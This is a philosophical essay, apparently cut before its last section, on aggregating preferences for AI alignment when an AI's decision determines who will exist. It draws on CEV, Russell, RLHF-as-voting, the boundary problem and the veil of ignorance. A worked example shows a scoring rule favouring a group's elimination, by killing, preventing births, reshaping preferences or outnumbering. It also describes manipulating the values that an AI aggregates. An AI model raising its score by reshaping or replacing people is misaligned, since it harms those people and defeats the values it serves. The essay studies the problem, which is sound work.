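# Aggregating people's values when the decision also determines who will exist

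## Why aggregation needs a fixed population

Preference aggregation means turning what many people want into one ranking of the options. Elections do this with ballots and markets with money, and social choice theory, a field between economics and political science, studies how well the different methods work. Since the early 2000s, some AI researchers have proposed aggregation as a way to decide what a very capable AI system should aim at when people disagree about what is good. The programmers would have the AI work out what everybody wants, combine the answers and act on the result, rather than write their own values into it. An aggregator is an AI or procedure that aggregates people's preferences or their welfare (how well their lives go).

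All of this assumes a list of people. Most decisions, such as setting a bus timetable or writing a chatbot's reply, leave much the same people in the world, so the list causes no problem. But a capable AI system might also advise on population policy, plan settlements in space, or create digital minds, which run on computers, may have welfare and may be copied. In those cases, the list that the aggregator needs to make the decision depends on the decision itself.

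### Standing, measurement and combination

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies three decisions in designing an aggregator. The first, standing, is whose preferences to include. The second, measurement, is how to find out what those people prefer, whether by asking them, watching them or, in the more futuristic proposals, reading their brains. The third, combination, is how to merge the separate preferences into one (Baum calls this "aggregation").

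Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, illustrates standing with a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its riders. Driving faster saves the riders time but pollutes everyone else's air. Even if the car measures its riders' wishes perfectly, it leaves out the pollution's effect on people outside, because they have no standing.

For combination, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a small election with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Three respectable methods then produce three different winners:

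- A Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff strikes out the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes on. A wins.
- Ranked pairs looks at head-to-head majorities and, when they run in a circle, drops the narrowest. B wins.

Changing the voters can also change the result, even if the methods stay the same. If two people who rank B first, C second and A third join the voters, all three methods elect B. If B is also the policy that would bring those two people into the world, it loses under two of the three methods when votes are counted before the decision, and wins under all three when they are counted after it.

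Baum argues that designers cannot leave these matters to the AI, because any process for deciding who counts must start with somebody who already counts. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue similarly in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that handing a moral question to a collective procedure moves the question elsewhere, often to where it is harder to see.

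### Two proposals for AI

The most ambitious method for aggregating people's values is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the goal for a superintelligent AI. He starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, even though he decided on A. CEV applies this distinction to everyone and to every question. The AI predicts what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, and it acts where those predictions agree.

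For Yudkowsky, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He also asks for less consensus to prevent something than to bring about something specific. The extrapolated volition is that of "humankind", and people still dispute who belongs in that group.

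In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The proposal relies on this uncertainty for safety, since a machine unsure of what its owner wants has some reason to defer and to let the owner switch it off. In Russell's simplest model of a machine serving two people, the machine maximises the sum of their utilities (numerical measures of how far each gets what he or she prefers). Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists aggregation across many people as an open problem.

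Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, groups CEV with Russell's proposal because both match the AI's values to the aggregate values of society. CEV extrapolates from a readout or model of a person's mind, and Russell's machine learns from what people do. Someone who does not exist yet has no mind to read or behavior to learn from. Either scheme can take such a person into account only through living people's concern for the future or through the AI's prediction of what the person will want. That prediction depends on which people the AI's decision brings into existence.

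### What the theory holds fixed

The notation of social choice theory included a fixed list of people long before anyone applied the theory to AI. A decision problem, as Baum and Slavkovik define it, has a set of alternatives and a set of voters $V$, each with preferences over the alternatives. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, the founding result of the modern field, uses the same setup. Arrow asked for a method that turns any collection of individual rankings into a consistent social ranking, puts A above B whenever everyone does, and compares A with B only by looking at how people rank those two. He proved that only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet all these conditions. The theorem allows people to have any preferences, but it assumes that the same people exist whether A or B is chosen.

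Current work on AI inherits this. Companies tune language models largely by reinforcement learning from human feedback: annotators compare pairs of replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which replies they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey this pipeline as a voting system in disguise. With unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every reply, the standard training objective ranks replies exactly as a Borda count would. A reply's score tracks the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. The survey's standard goal is average welfare, which, with $V$ written for the population of annotators, is

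$$W(y) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim V}\,[\,r_i(y)\,]$$

or in words, the average over people $i$ in $V$ of how much each values the reply $y$. Halpern and colleagues devote a section to what goes wrong when near-copies of one reply crowd the list of candidates and skew the scores. Near-copies of one annotator could skew them too, but $V$ stays put throughout and the question does not come up.

Conitzer and colleagues begin their discussion of who should give feedback by assuming a "stakeholder population" of people whom the system will affect. They then consider representative samples, elected delegates, and spokespeople for small children and animals, which are all ways of hearing from a population that is already fixed. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) focuses more on consequences and derives training methods that maximise total welfare within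 limits on harm to individuals or groups. It is unclear whether such limits do anything for people who might never exist.

For tuning a chatbot the fixed list is a sensible simplification. No single answer about tax law decides who will be alive in 2100. The trouble starts when somebody takes the same formula and hands it to a system whose choices do decide that. The population then depends on the option, and the formula becomes

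$$W(y) = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim V(y)}\,[\,r_i(y)\,]$$

where $y$ appears twice. An option can now score well by giving people more of what they want, or by changing who the people are. A school can raise its average mark by teaching better or by admitting different pupils, and the average alone does not reveal which it did.

### Same people, same number, different number

Philosophers classify choices by how much they affect who will exist. In a same-people choice, exactly the same people exist whatever happens, so the population is fixed. In a same-number choice, each option has the same number of people, but not all the same people. In a different-number choice, the number of people also varies between options. Same-number and different-number choices both have a variable population.

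A policy can change who will exist even if it isn't about population. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared two energy policies, the riskier of which would make living standards slightly higher for two centuries. That difference would change the details of people's lives, including whom they marry, and so which children they have. After two hundred years, the two policies would have produced different people. Anyone who fared badly under the risky policy could hardly say it was worse for them, since they would never have existed without it. This is known as the non-identity problem.

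People can make different-number choices deliberately. Russell cites China's one-child policy of 1979 and expects people to ask AI systems for help with climate change, where the proposed solutions may well involve limiting or even reducing the population. He suspects that the theory of rational preference is missing some basic axioms for comparing populations of different sizes (the rival rules for this are called population axiologies). He says we may come to regret this gap if machines start making such comparisons before we fill it.

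### A worked example

Suppose each person has ten preferences, and a person's welfare is the number that are satisfied. For some people, 10 units of resources satisfy all ten. Others want things that take up land, quiet or other people's time, and 40 units satisfy only eight. The aggregator has 2,200 units to allocate and chooses what the next generation will be like.

| Option | Next generation | Units used | Total welfare | Average welfare | Welfare of the worst off |
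|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 60 cheap, 40 costly | 2,200 | 920 | 9.2 | 8 |
| PHASE OUT | 100 cheap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| ENLARGE | 220 cheap | 2,200 | 2,200 | 10 | 10 |

Choosing between KEEP and PHASE OUT is a same-number choice, and adding ENLARGE makes it a different-number choice. The three most familiar ways of scoring a society are by total welfare, average welfare and the welfare of the worst off, and people who favour one tend to have serious objections to the others. KEEP scores lowest on all three here, below even PHASE OUT, which leaves more than half the budget unspent.

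Nobody dies in any of the three options, and people with modest wants don't gain, since all ten of their preferences are satisfied in every option. The average rises from 9.2 to 10 only because other people, who score 10, exist in place of the 40% who would have scored 8. ENLARGE applies the same arithmetic to resources. The 40 units that support one person with demanding wants at welfare 8 would support four people with modest wants at welfare 10 each, so 160 people with modest wants could exist in place of forty with demanding ones.

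If the hundred people in KEEP already exist, the aggregator decides only how to share out the 2,200 units. The best choice on all three measures is then to use 600 units to satisfy the wants that need few units and give the other 1,600, or 73% of the total, to the forty people whose wants need many. These forty are the worst off, so giving priority to the worst off favours them especially strongly. Once the aggregator also chooses who exists, the same priority favours a world without them, because the quickest way to raise the lowest score is to leave out the people with low scores. The forty are then never born and cannot object, and whether a decision can wrong people who never exist is disputed.

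Giving costly wants more weight, on the grounds that they may go deeper, doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough weight gives the aggregator a reason to leave out people with cheap wants instead. If each satisfied costly want counts 1.25 times as much as a cheap one, KEEP matches the other two options on average welfare and on the welfare of the worst off. On total welfare, that weight brings KEEP level only with PHASE OUT, and matching ENLARGE takes a weight of five. Above 1.25, people with cheap wants lower the average, so the aggregator would do better on average welfare with a smaller generation made up only of people with costly wants.

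### Disfavoured groups and four routes to elimination

A group is disfavoured if its presence lowers an outcome's score under the aggregator's rule. Disfavoured people can still have good lives. The forty in the example get eight of their ten wishes, which is a good life by most standards. Whether a group is disfavoured also depends on the alternatives. A rule that maximises average welfare disfavours the forty even if nothing else changes when they vanish, because the average rises from 9.2 to 10. Total welfare falls from 920 to 600 in that case, so a rule that maximises the total disfavours them only when their resources can support somebody else.

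There are four routes by which an aggregator could eliminate such a group, or at least its influence:

1. Killing its members. If the forty already exist, their deaths raise the average at once, and with forty cheap replacements the total rises too.
2. Preventing their births, as PHASE OUT and ENLARGE do.
3. Changing their preferences. Give the forty cheap wants and the table shows the same figures as for PHASE OUT, with every individual still alive. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, warns of a machine that gradually moulds a person's preferences in directions that make them easier to satisfy.
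4. Outnumbering them. Double the budget to 4,400 units, keep the forty exactly as they are and spend the rest on people with cheap wants. There are now 280 of those, and the forty have gone from 40% of the population to 12.5% without losing a single unit or a single satisfied wish. Further doublings would leave them with next to no say in anything the aggregator decides by counting heads.

People could use some of these routes to bias an aggregator from outside. GCRI's summary of *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to alter the society whose values the AI adopts. In the worked example, no manipulator is needed because the scoring rule already favours the change.

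A safeguard for disfavoured groups therefore has to cover all four routes. A ban on killing leaves PHASE OUT at or near the top of the table. A guarantee that people like the forty will continue to be born does not stop the aggregator from persuading them to change their tastes at twenty, or from outnumbering them seven to one with people who are easier to please.

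## Deciding whose preferences count

Suppose a hundred people are alive today, sixty with wants that take few resources to satisfy and forty with wants that take many. The aggregator will choose between KEEP, PHASE OUT and ENLARGE based on people's preferences, and its designers have to decide whose preferences count. The hundred people alive today have an obvious claim, but the next generation will have to live with the result, and who is born into that generation may depend on which option is chosen.

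Write $E(y)$ for everyone who is alive today or will be later if the aggregator chooses option $y$. There are four main candidates for $V$, the list of people with standing:

- Under the present rule, $V$ is everyone alive at a set date, such as the day the system starts running.
- Under the necessary-people rule, $V$ is everyone who exists whatever the aggregator chooses, or $\bigcap_y E(y)$.
- Under the resulting-people rule, each option has its own list, $V(y) = E(y)$, of the people who exist if the aggregator chooses it.
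- Under the possible-people rule, $V$ is everyone who exists under at least one option, or $\bigcup_y E(y)$.

If the population is fixed and nobody is still to be born, the four lists are identical, so designers don't have to choose between them.

### People alive at a set date

The main attraction of the present rule, which counts only the preferences of people alive now, is that the same people count whichever option wins, so the aggregator can't raise its score by swapping one set of people for another. Living people also have minds to model and behaviour to learn from.

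CEV uses this rule. Yudkowsky would start with the humans who exist when the AI begins work and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to add others, such as chimpanzees, in a later round. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki article on the proposal, defends this starting list against wider ones. If mammals ought to have a say, humans who knew more and had thought longer would presumably give them one, but including them from the outset could make a mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might also want things that horrify everyone else.

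The article concedes that these two arguments would equally justify the programmers in extrapolating only their own preferences. It argues against doing so on political grounds. Unlike animals and the dead, living people can back the project, put up with it, withdraw their support or fight over it, so "everyone alive" is a natural group for them to settle on.

The case for counting only living people is harder to make when the people left out are the unborn. Arbital includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who have no more political power than the unborn, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes. People born the following year will live in it too. A commenter on the article doubts that the living are an obvious stopping point, and imagines three people with other proposals. Carol, who is rich, asks for weight in proportion to current influence. Dennis asks to include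 everyone who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, asks to include the people who would have existed in future generations.

Under the present rule, who is in the next generation depends on what this generation wants. If each group wants everyone in the next generation to be like itself, PHASE OUT beats KEEP by 60 votes to 40. If the sixty only want some people like them in the next generation, KEEP already gives them that, and the forty probably get their way. CEV also takes account of how strongly people feel. If the aggregator simply adds up strength of feeling, KEEP wins once each of the forty cares more than 1.5 times as much as each of the sixty. The forty may well care that much more, since their kind would disappear under PHASE OUT, but they might not.

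It is also hard to measure how much living people care about later ones. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted future gains and losses at rates from −6%, which values the future more than the present, to infinity, which gives the future no value. Much of the spread seems to come from how the researchers measured it, so their choice of method could determine whether people born later count at all. Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years, so the present rule could deny standing to nearly everyone who will ever live.

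Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would vote to strip the other 20% of their say, or to ensure that the 20% grew up sharing the majority's outlook. He would let a "Last Judge" examine the outcome and stop the AI, but not correct the outcome. Arbital suggests a further check, in which the AI uses the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors to approve or reject humanity's. If humanity's is rejected, the AI repeats the extrapolation without any part of people's volitions that would ignore others' welfare if it had the power to. This protects the minority only if the contributors care about them.

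A separate dispute is whether the list should contain only humans. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares CEV with an AI that extrapolates the values of only men, or of only the chief executive of the lab that built it. An AI that extrapolated only men's values might still look after women's interests, but few people would accept the scheme on that basis. Humans' treatment of farm animals makes it seem even less likely that extrapolated humans would look after other species. Moret would therefore include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient (able to have good or bad experiences). The most serious worry is about digital minds, which may be easy to copy and whose suffering may be hard to detect, so an AI serving only humans might let them suffer on an enormous scale.

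Moret allows that other considerations could outweigh this case, but the comparison with men is hard to rebut. Arbital's political argument doesn't rebut it, because the same argument would have justified excluding women in any society where they had no power to object. Designers would still need one of the four rules whether or not they count animals and digital minds, since each rule can cover humans alone or all sentient beings.

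### Necessary people

If people are given a say so that they can protect themselves, it makes sense to give one to those whom the decision can make better or worse off. People who exist under every option clearly qualify. The necessary-people rule also uses the same list of people for every option, which again stops the aggregator from gaining by swapping people.

However, almost nobody in the future qualifies, for the same reason that Parfit's two energy policies lead to different people. He explains in *The Further Future* that who we are depends partly on when our parents conceived us. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö doubts that there are any necessary people left a couple of generations after a major political decision. If there are exceptions, they probably live somewhere so isolated that the decision makes little difference to them, since anyone it affects more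 probably owes their existence to it. The rule therefore counts future people's preferences only when the decision hardly affects them.

In the worked example, if the three options lead to different couples and different conceptions, no member of the next generation exists under all three. $V$ then contains only the hundred people now alive, and PHASE OUT wins by 60 to 40, as it did under the present rule.

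The list also depends on which options are considered. Tännsjö points out that governments could now end the human race in a nuclear war. If that counts as an option, then no one who has yet to be conceived exists under every option, even if no one would choose nuclear war. An aggregator that chooses which options to consider could therefore take away future people's standing by adding an option it will never select.

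### People who will exist under the chosen option

The resulting-people rule consults the people who will have to live with a decision, which seems fair, and it doesn't count anyone who never exists. Suppose the aggregator predicts, for each option, whether those people would approve of the choice. The hundred people in PHASE OUT and the 220 in ENLARGE all approve, because they get everything they want and would never have lived otherwise. The hundred in KEEP also approve, including the forty who get only eight wishes out of ten, because a different choice would have produced other people in their place. Since everyone approves whichever option is chosen, their approval gives the aggregator no reason to prefer one.

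Crespi (2011) concludes from this that, on conventional ethical premises, the living have no obligations to distant future people, because those people would endorse any policy that was a condition of their existence. Tännsjö thinks something has gone wrong. He imagines one policy that leads to ten billion very happy people and another that leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever policy a government picks, representatives of the resulting people will report that their constituents are happy with the choice, but it would be strange if that meant the government could do as it liked.

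Requiring people's approval can still rule out some futures. People whose lives were worse than not living at all would protest, as Tännsjö grants. People can also be glad to be alive and still condemn the decision that led to their existence, just as someone whose grandparents met in a refugee camp can condemn the war that put them there. Crespi's claim therefore seems to hold only if people judge policies solely by their own interests. However, an aggregator that shapes the next generation could also pick people who would approve on principle.

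Yudkowsky allows for something similar in CEV. Different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end states, each the best by its own criterion. He accepts this as long as people end up somewhere nice to live, but the forty might object.

The aggregator could measure how satisfied the resulting people would be, instead of whether they would approve. That does produce a ranking, but the aggregator can then raise its score by changing who exists. Moret considers an AI that does whatever best fulfils the extrapolated volitions of the beings who will exist after it acts. Such an AI could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and then neglect everyone else.

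Moret instead proposes an updated version of the present rule. At each moment, the AI serves the beings that exist then. If its action creates new beings, it counts them in later decisions, but they have no say in the decision to create them. Existing beings' extrapolated volitions would reflect an understanding of how the system works, so these beings would not choose to create minds whose preferences would overwhelm their own.

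This blocks the simplest way of gaming the score, but it does little for the forty people who oppose PHASE OUT. If PHASE OUT wins the first round by 60 to 40, everyone in the next generation has wants that are easy to satisfy, and eventually nobody is left who would vote to reverse the decision. A majority that thinks ahead also has a reason to create people who will side with it. Moret thinks the AI would almost certainly help suffering digital minds once they had standing, but they would get standing only after someone had created them.

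### All possible people

The possible-people rule leaves nobody out. Baum describes a case where this would matter. A poll found that most Americans opposed a range of human enhancement technologies, so an AI that follows human preferences might prevent enhanced "posthumans" from ever existing. If posthumans' preferences counted before they existed, the AI could balance their desire to exist against humans' desire to stay as they are.

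The same rule would count the preferences of the people with costly wants who are never born under PHASE OUT, and of everybody who might replace them. If we leave aside the present hundred people and assume that nobody appears in more than one version of the next generation, there are 420 possible people: 100 in KEEP, 100 in PHASE OUT and 220 in ENLARGE. If each votes for the option in which they exist, ENLARGE wins with 52% of the vote.

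Weighting the votes by what each person has at stake doesn't help. If non-existence counts as zero, the weighted votes equal total welfare, which is 920 for KEEP, 1,000 for PHASE OUT and 2,200 for ENLARGE.

Tännsjö reasons the same way about his two policies. If everyone gets one vote, the eleven billion people with poor lives outvote the ten billion happy ones, which looks wrong. If votes are weighted by stakes, the happy people win, but only until the other group is large enough. If a very happy life scores 100 and a life barely worth living scores 1, just over a trillion people with lives of the second kind outvote ten billion with lives of the first. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö, who believes in maximising total welfare, is willing to accept it. He still thinks the exercise is too fanciful for a theory of democracy, because it is hard to see how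 not creating someone affects anybody.

The designers must define a possible person before doing any of this arithmetic, and their definition decides the result. Suppose they include digital minds that need one unit of resources each. The budget of 2,200 units would support 2,200 of them, more than five times the other 420 combined, so the digital minds win. If the designers include only biological humans, ENLARGE wins. If they include only the children whom the present hundred would have without interference, KEEP might win.

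### The boundary problem

Political theorists have long argued about a similar circle, the boundary problem. A group can't vote on its membership until somebody has settled who may vote. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum on its future could be held in Northern Ireland alone, in the whole United Kingdom, or in the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic together, and sincere democrats disagree about which would be legitimate. Arrhenius argues in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that a democratic method isn't enough unless the right group uses it.

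Baum notes the parallel with standing, the question of whose preferences count. The four rules are competing answers to the question of whom an AI would consult first if its designers left it to decide who has standing.

The most popular solution is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to the people whom a decision affects. Arrhenius imagines American voters choosing between a nuclear test in Nevada and one near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico. They choose the border, which is undemocratic under the all-affected principle because the Mexicans affected have no say. The main alternative is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people whom the resulting laws bind. Arrhenius finds a version of this principle too narrow because it excludes the Danes, who aren't bound by Swedish law but would like a say about Swedish nuclear plants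 just across the water from Copenhagen.

Critics of the all-affected principle object that people would first have to vote on who is affected, and before that on who may take part in that vote, and so on. Arrhenius replies that no vote is necessary, because we can work out whom the decision affects from a theory of people's interests and a study of the consequences. His reply seems right for the nuclear test, where the Mexicans exist whatever the Americans decide.

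The all-affected principle works less well when the decision also determines who exists. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin reads the principle broadly enough to give a vote to people far outside a state's borders. An equally broad reading across time leads to the possible-people rule, but only on a theory of interests in which bringing people into existence affects them. Tännsjö thinks that in the ordinary sense it doesn't. He holds that political decisions affect hardly anyone beyond the next few generations, so the principle gives people in the distant future no say. Someone who thinks that creating people does affect them will get a very different list of voters from the same principle.

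The all-subjected principle avoids this dispute because a person born in ENLARGE lives under the aggregator's decisions whether or not being born was a benefit. But the people subject to those decisions differ from option to option, so the principle gives the same result as the resulting-people rule: three unanimous approvals.

Heyward asked in 2008 whether the all-affected principle can include future persons. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, draws on Heyward to suggest that people who don't exist yet may have potential interests, though they have no actual ones. They are "token" individuals, without specific identities. On this approach, a representative could speak for whoever is alive in 2100 without knowing who they will be.

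Tännsjö rejects a similar argument about nuclear waste because each of the people who eventually live near the waste would owe their existence to what earlier generations did with it. A representative of future people could still insist on clean water, since anyone who might exist would want it. The worked example is harder because what the next generation will want depends on which option is chosen. A representative of "the next generation, whoever they are" would see that its average member does better under PHASE OUT than under KEEP, and might well vote for PHASE OUT.

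In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller finds neither principle satisfactory. He thinks theorists have focused too narrowly on who may vote, and should also consider where a decision applies and which issues belong on the agenda. Designers could follow this advice by taking the make-up of the next generation off the aggregator's agenda. That would stop the aggregator from deliberately choosing PHASE OUT, but its decisions about energy or housing would still change who is born.

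Tännsjö prefers to give up aggregating interests for decisions about the distant future. He would have the present generation vote on which option is morally right, rather than on which one they want, so nobody has to decide whether a merely possible person has interests. Condorcet's jury theorem gives some mathematical support for trusting such a vote. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if voters are, on average, more likely than not to be right, but less likely if they are worse than chance.

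But people voting on what is right need some standard of rightness. Baum points out that using the crowd's own verdict as that standard would be circular, so the standard has to come from a moral view that somebody already holds. Many designers turned to aggregation to avoid imposing such a view. On Tännsjö's approach, the sixty might vote for KEEP despite preferring successors like themselves, but only if they thought it wrong to phase the forty out, and they would need a reason to think so.

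## Choosing impartially when existence is at stake

One way to look for such a reason is to ask what the sixty would choose if they didn't know which group they belonged to, since people who don't know their own position can't favour it. Philosophers call this a veil of ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a chooser behind the veil would maximise welfare, while the philosopher John Rawls argued that people behind it would put the worst off first. Both had in mind a society whose members exist whatever the chooser picks. Anyone who applies the veil to KEEP, PHASE OUT and ENLARGE must first say whether the chooser might turn out to be a person who is never born, and how good or bad that would be.

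### The veil with a fixed population

Harsanyi's chooser, whom economists call the impartial observer, has an equal chance of becoming each member of society. William Vickrey had published the same idea in 1945 and later pictured the chooser as a potential immigrant who could land in anybody's circumstances. As Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, sets out, a rational chooser in this position maximises expected utility, which means weighting the value of each result by its probability. With $n$ people, each position has probability $1/n$. If $u_i(y)$ is person $i$'s welfare under option $y$, the chooser maximises

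$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(y)$$

which is average welfare. As long as $n$ is the same for every option, ranking by the average and ranking by the total give the same order, so nobody has to choose between them.

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) withholds more information. He imagines people agreeing on principles of justice in an "original position", where they don't know their class, talents, aims in life, attitude to risk or generation. They also don't know the odds of ending up in any particular position, so they can't work out an average. Rawls expects them to make the worst position as good as possible, a rule called maximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he thinks they would adopt principles that guarantee equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and allow economic inequalities only where these do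 the most for the least advantaged.

If the hundred people in KEEP already exist, both versions protect the forty. Giving everyone 22 units would waste more than half of what the sixty receive, since they need only 10 each. If each costly wish takes five units, each of the forty would get four wishes. Average welfare would be 7.6, and the worst off would be at 4. KEEP's own division gives an average of 9.2 and a minimum of 8, so Harsanyi's chooser would prefer it for its higher average and Rawls's parties for its higher minimum.

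Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested whether people behind a veil favour the worst off when they choose principles for an AI. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from their own fields, some much richer than others. The other three members were bots, though most participants thought they were human. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, which was either to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with rich fields. One group chose behind a veil, before learning which field was theirs, and a control group chose afterwards.

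In the first study, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged by 9.3, with a wide confidence interval of 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger preregistered studies, of about 890 people each, it multiplied the odds by 2.6 and 2.2. In a fourth study, where participants knew that the others were bots, it multiplied them by 4.5. The effect disappeared in the fifth, where Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The effect therefore seems to depend on the wording as well as the veil.

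Participants later received a new field at random and chose again. In the second study, some who had chosen the principle that favors the disadvantaged now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% of the veil group chose it again, compared with 30% of the control group. Their explanations suggest that they were thinking more about fairness than about avoiding risk. Behind the veil in the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%.

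These results favour Rawls's prediction over Harsanyi's, but only for a fixed group. All four fields had an owner whichever principle the participant picked. Participants could not choose an assistant that replaced the owners of poor fields with people who would have rich ones, although that would also have raised the smallest harvest.

### Different lotteries, different population ethics

To let the population vary, set aside the hundred people alive now, and write $E(y)$ for the next generation under option $y$ and $n(y)$ for its size. The simplest extension of Harsanyi's lottery keeps the chooser certain to exist. Under each option, they have an equal chance of being each person in that option's next generation, so their expected welfare is

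$$\frac{1}{n(y)}\sum_{i\in E(y)} u_i(y)$$

This is still average welfare, but $n(y)$ now differs between options, so average and total can rank them differently.

Alternatively, the chooser might be any of $N$ possible people, including those who are never born under the chosen option. Hammond does this by adding non-existence to the list of things that can happen to a person. Every option then has the same $N$ people in it, some of whom don't exist. If non-existence is worth $c$ to the chooser, their expected welfare is

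$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i\in E(y)} u_i(y) + (N-n(y))\,c\right] = c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in E(y)}\bigl(u_i(y)-c\bigr)$$

Since $c$ and $N$ are the same for every option, only the last sum affects the ranking. Hammond sets $c$ at zero, which makes the sum equal to total welfare. With a higher $c$, a new person improves the outcome only if their welfare exceeds $c$, a threshold economists call a critical level. Enlarging the draw, such as by adding possible digital minds that none of the options would create, shrinks the differences between scores but does not change the ranking.

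The lottery's effect is clearest when the forty are left out and nobody replaces them, which raises the average but lowers the total. A chooser who is certain to exist therefore prefers the sixty alone to KEEP, while a chooser who might be any possible person, and who values non-existence at 0, prefers KEEP. The second chooser is indifferent at $c = 8$ and prefers the sixty alone at $c = 9$, by 60 to 20.

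None of these choosers is biased towards anyone. Impartiality requires every place in the draw to have the same odds, whether it belongs to one of the forty or one of the sixty. It doesn't settle whether people who are never born have places, or what such a place is worth. Whoever specifies the lottery has therefore already picked a rule for comparing populations, and can't cite the chooser's verdict as independent support for that rule. An AI designer who instructs a system to do "what an impartial chooser would pick" has left open the main question of how to compare populations.

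The lotteries differ much less on phasing the forty out and replacing them. The table gives each chooser's score for the three options, assuming that the possible people are the 420 who appear in at least one option.

| Chooser | KEEP | PHASE OUT | ENLARGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to exist, maximises expected welfare | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Any of 420 possible people, non-existence worth 0 | 2.19 | 2.38 | 5.24 |
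| Any of 420 possible people, non-existence worth 9 | 9.05 | 9.24 | 9.52 |
| Certain to exist, maximin | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Any of 420 possible people, non-existence worth 0, maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KEEP does not win in any row. If the chooser is certain to exist, the forty have no place in PHASE OUT, so the chooser has no chance of being one of them and losing out. Including possible people gives places in the draw both to the forty and to the people who would replace them. Moving from KEEP to PHASE OUT then turns forty places worth 8 into places worth nothing or $c$, and forty places worth nothing or $c$ into places worth 10. An impartial chooser can't care whose places they are. In the last row the options tie because maximin compares only the worst places, and each option leaves some possible person unborn.

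This doesn't depend on the particular numbers for $c$ or on how cautious the chooser is. If we rank the positions in KEEP and in PHASE OUT from worst to best, each position in PHASE OUT is at least as good as the one with the same rank in KEEP. So a chooser who cares only about their own welfare, and prefers more of it, has no reason to pick KEEP over PHASE OUT.

A chooser who might turn out to be any possible person, and who maximises expected welfare, does best with ENLARGE if they value non-existence at less than 10. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, quotes a writer named Mackay who welcomed this kind of result. Mackay thought justice requires choosing the beings that get the most happiness from their resources, as an engineer chooses the boilers that get the most steam from their coal.

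### Comparing one kind of life with another

All these scores count a person with eight satisfied wishes that took many resources to satisfy as worse off than a person with ten that took few. Behind a veil of ignorance, the chooser has to compare what living each life would be like, and it isn't obvious how.

Hammond gives the example of a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan who must go to a game together. A chooser who might be either has to compare being the cricket enthusiast, bored at the baseball, with being the baseball fan, baffled by the cricket. Each person's choices reveal how strongly they prefer one game to the other, but not how their enjoyment compares with anyone else's. Prasanta Pattanaik pointed out in 1968 that this leaves Harsanyi's sum undetermined, because multiplying one person's utilities by any positive number describes that person's preferences equally well. If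 the multiplier is large enough, that person's preferences alone determine which option has the highest sum.

Hammond's remedy is to let the chooser compare lotteries with unequal odds. Suppose a chooser is indifferent between certainly being one of the forty and a lottery with an 80% chance of being one of the sixty and a 20% chance of never existing. If non-existence is valued at zero, the forty's lives are worth 80% as much as the sixty's, and the figures of 8 and 10 are right. Another chooser might be indifferent between certainly being one of the forty and certainly being one of the sixty. For that chooser, each costly wish counts 1.25 times as much as a cheap one, and KEEP ties with PHASE OUT.

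Harsanyi hoped that everyone in the original position would make the same comparisons, but Hammond finds that nobody has shown they would. If the sixty and the forty each think their own kind of life is better, they will still disagree behind the veil.

### Rawls's parties and the next generation

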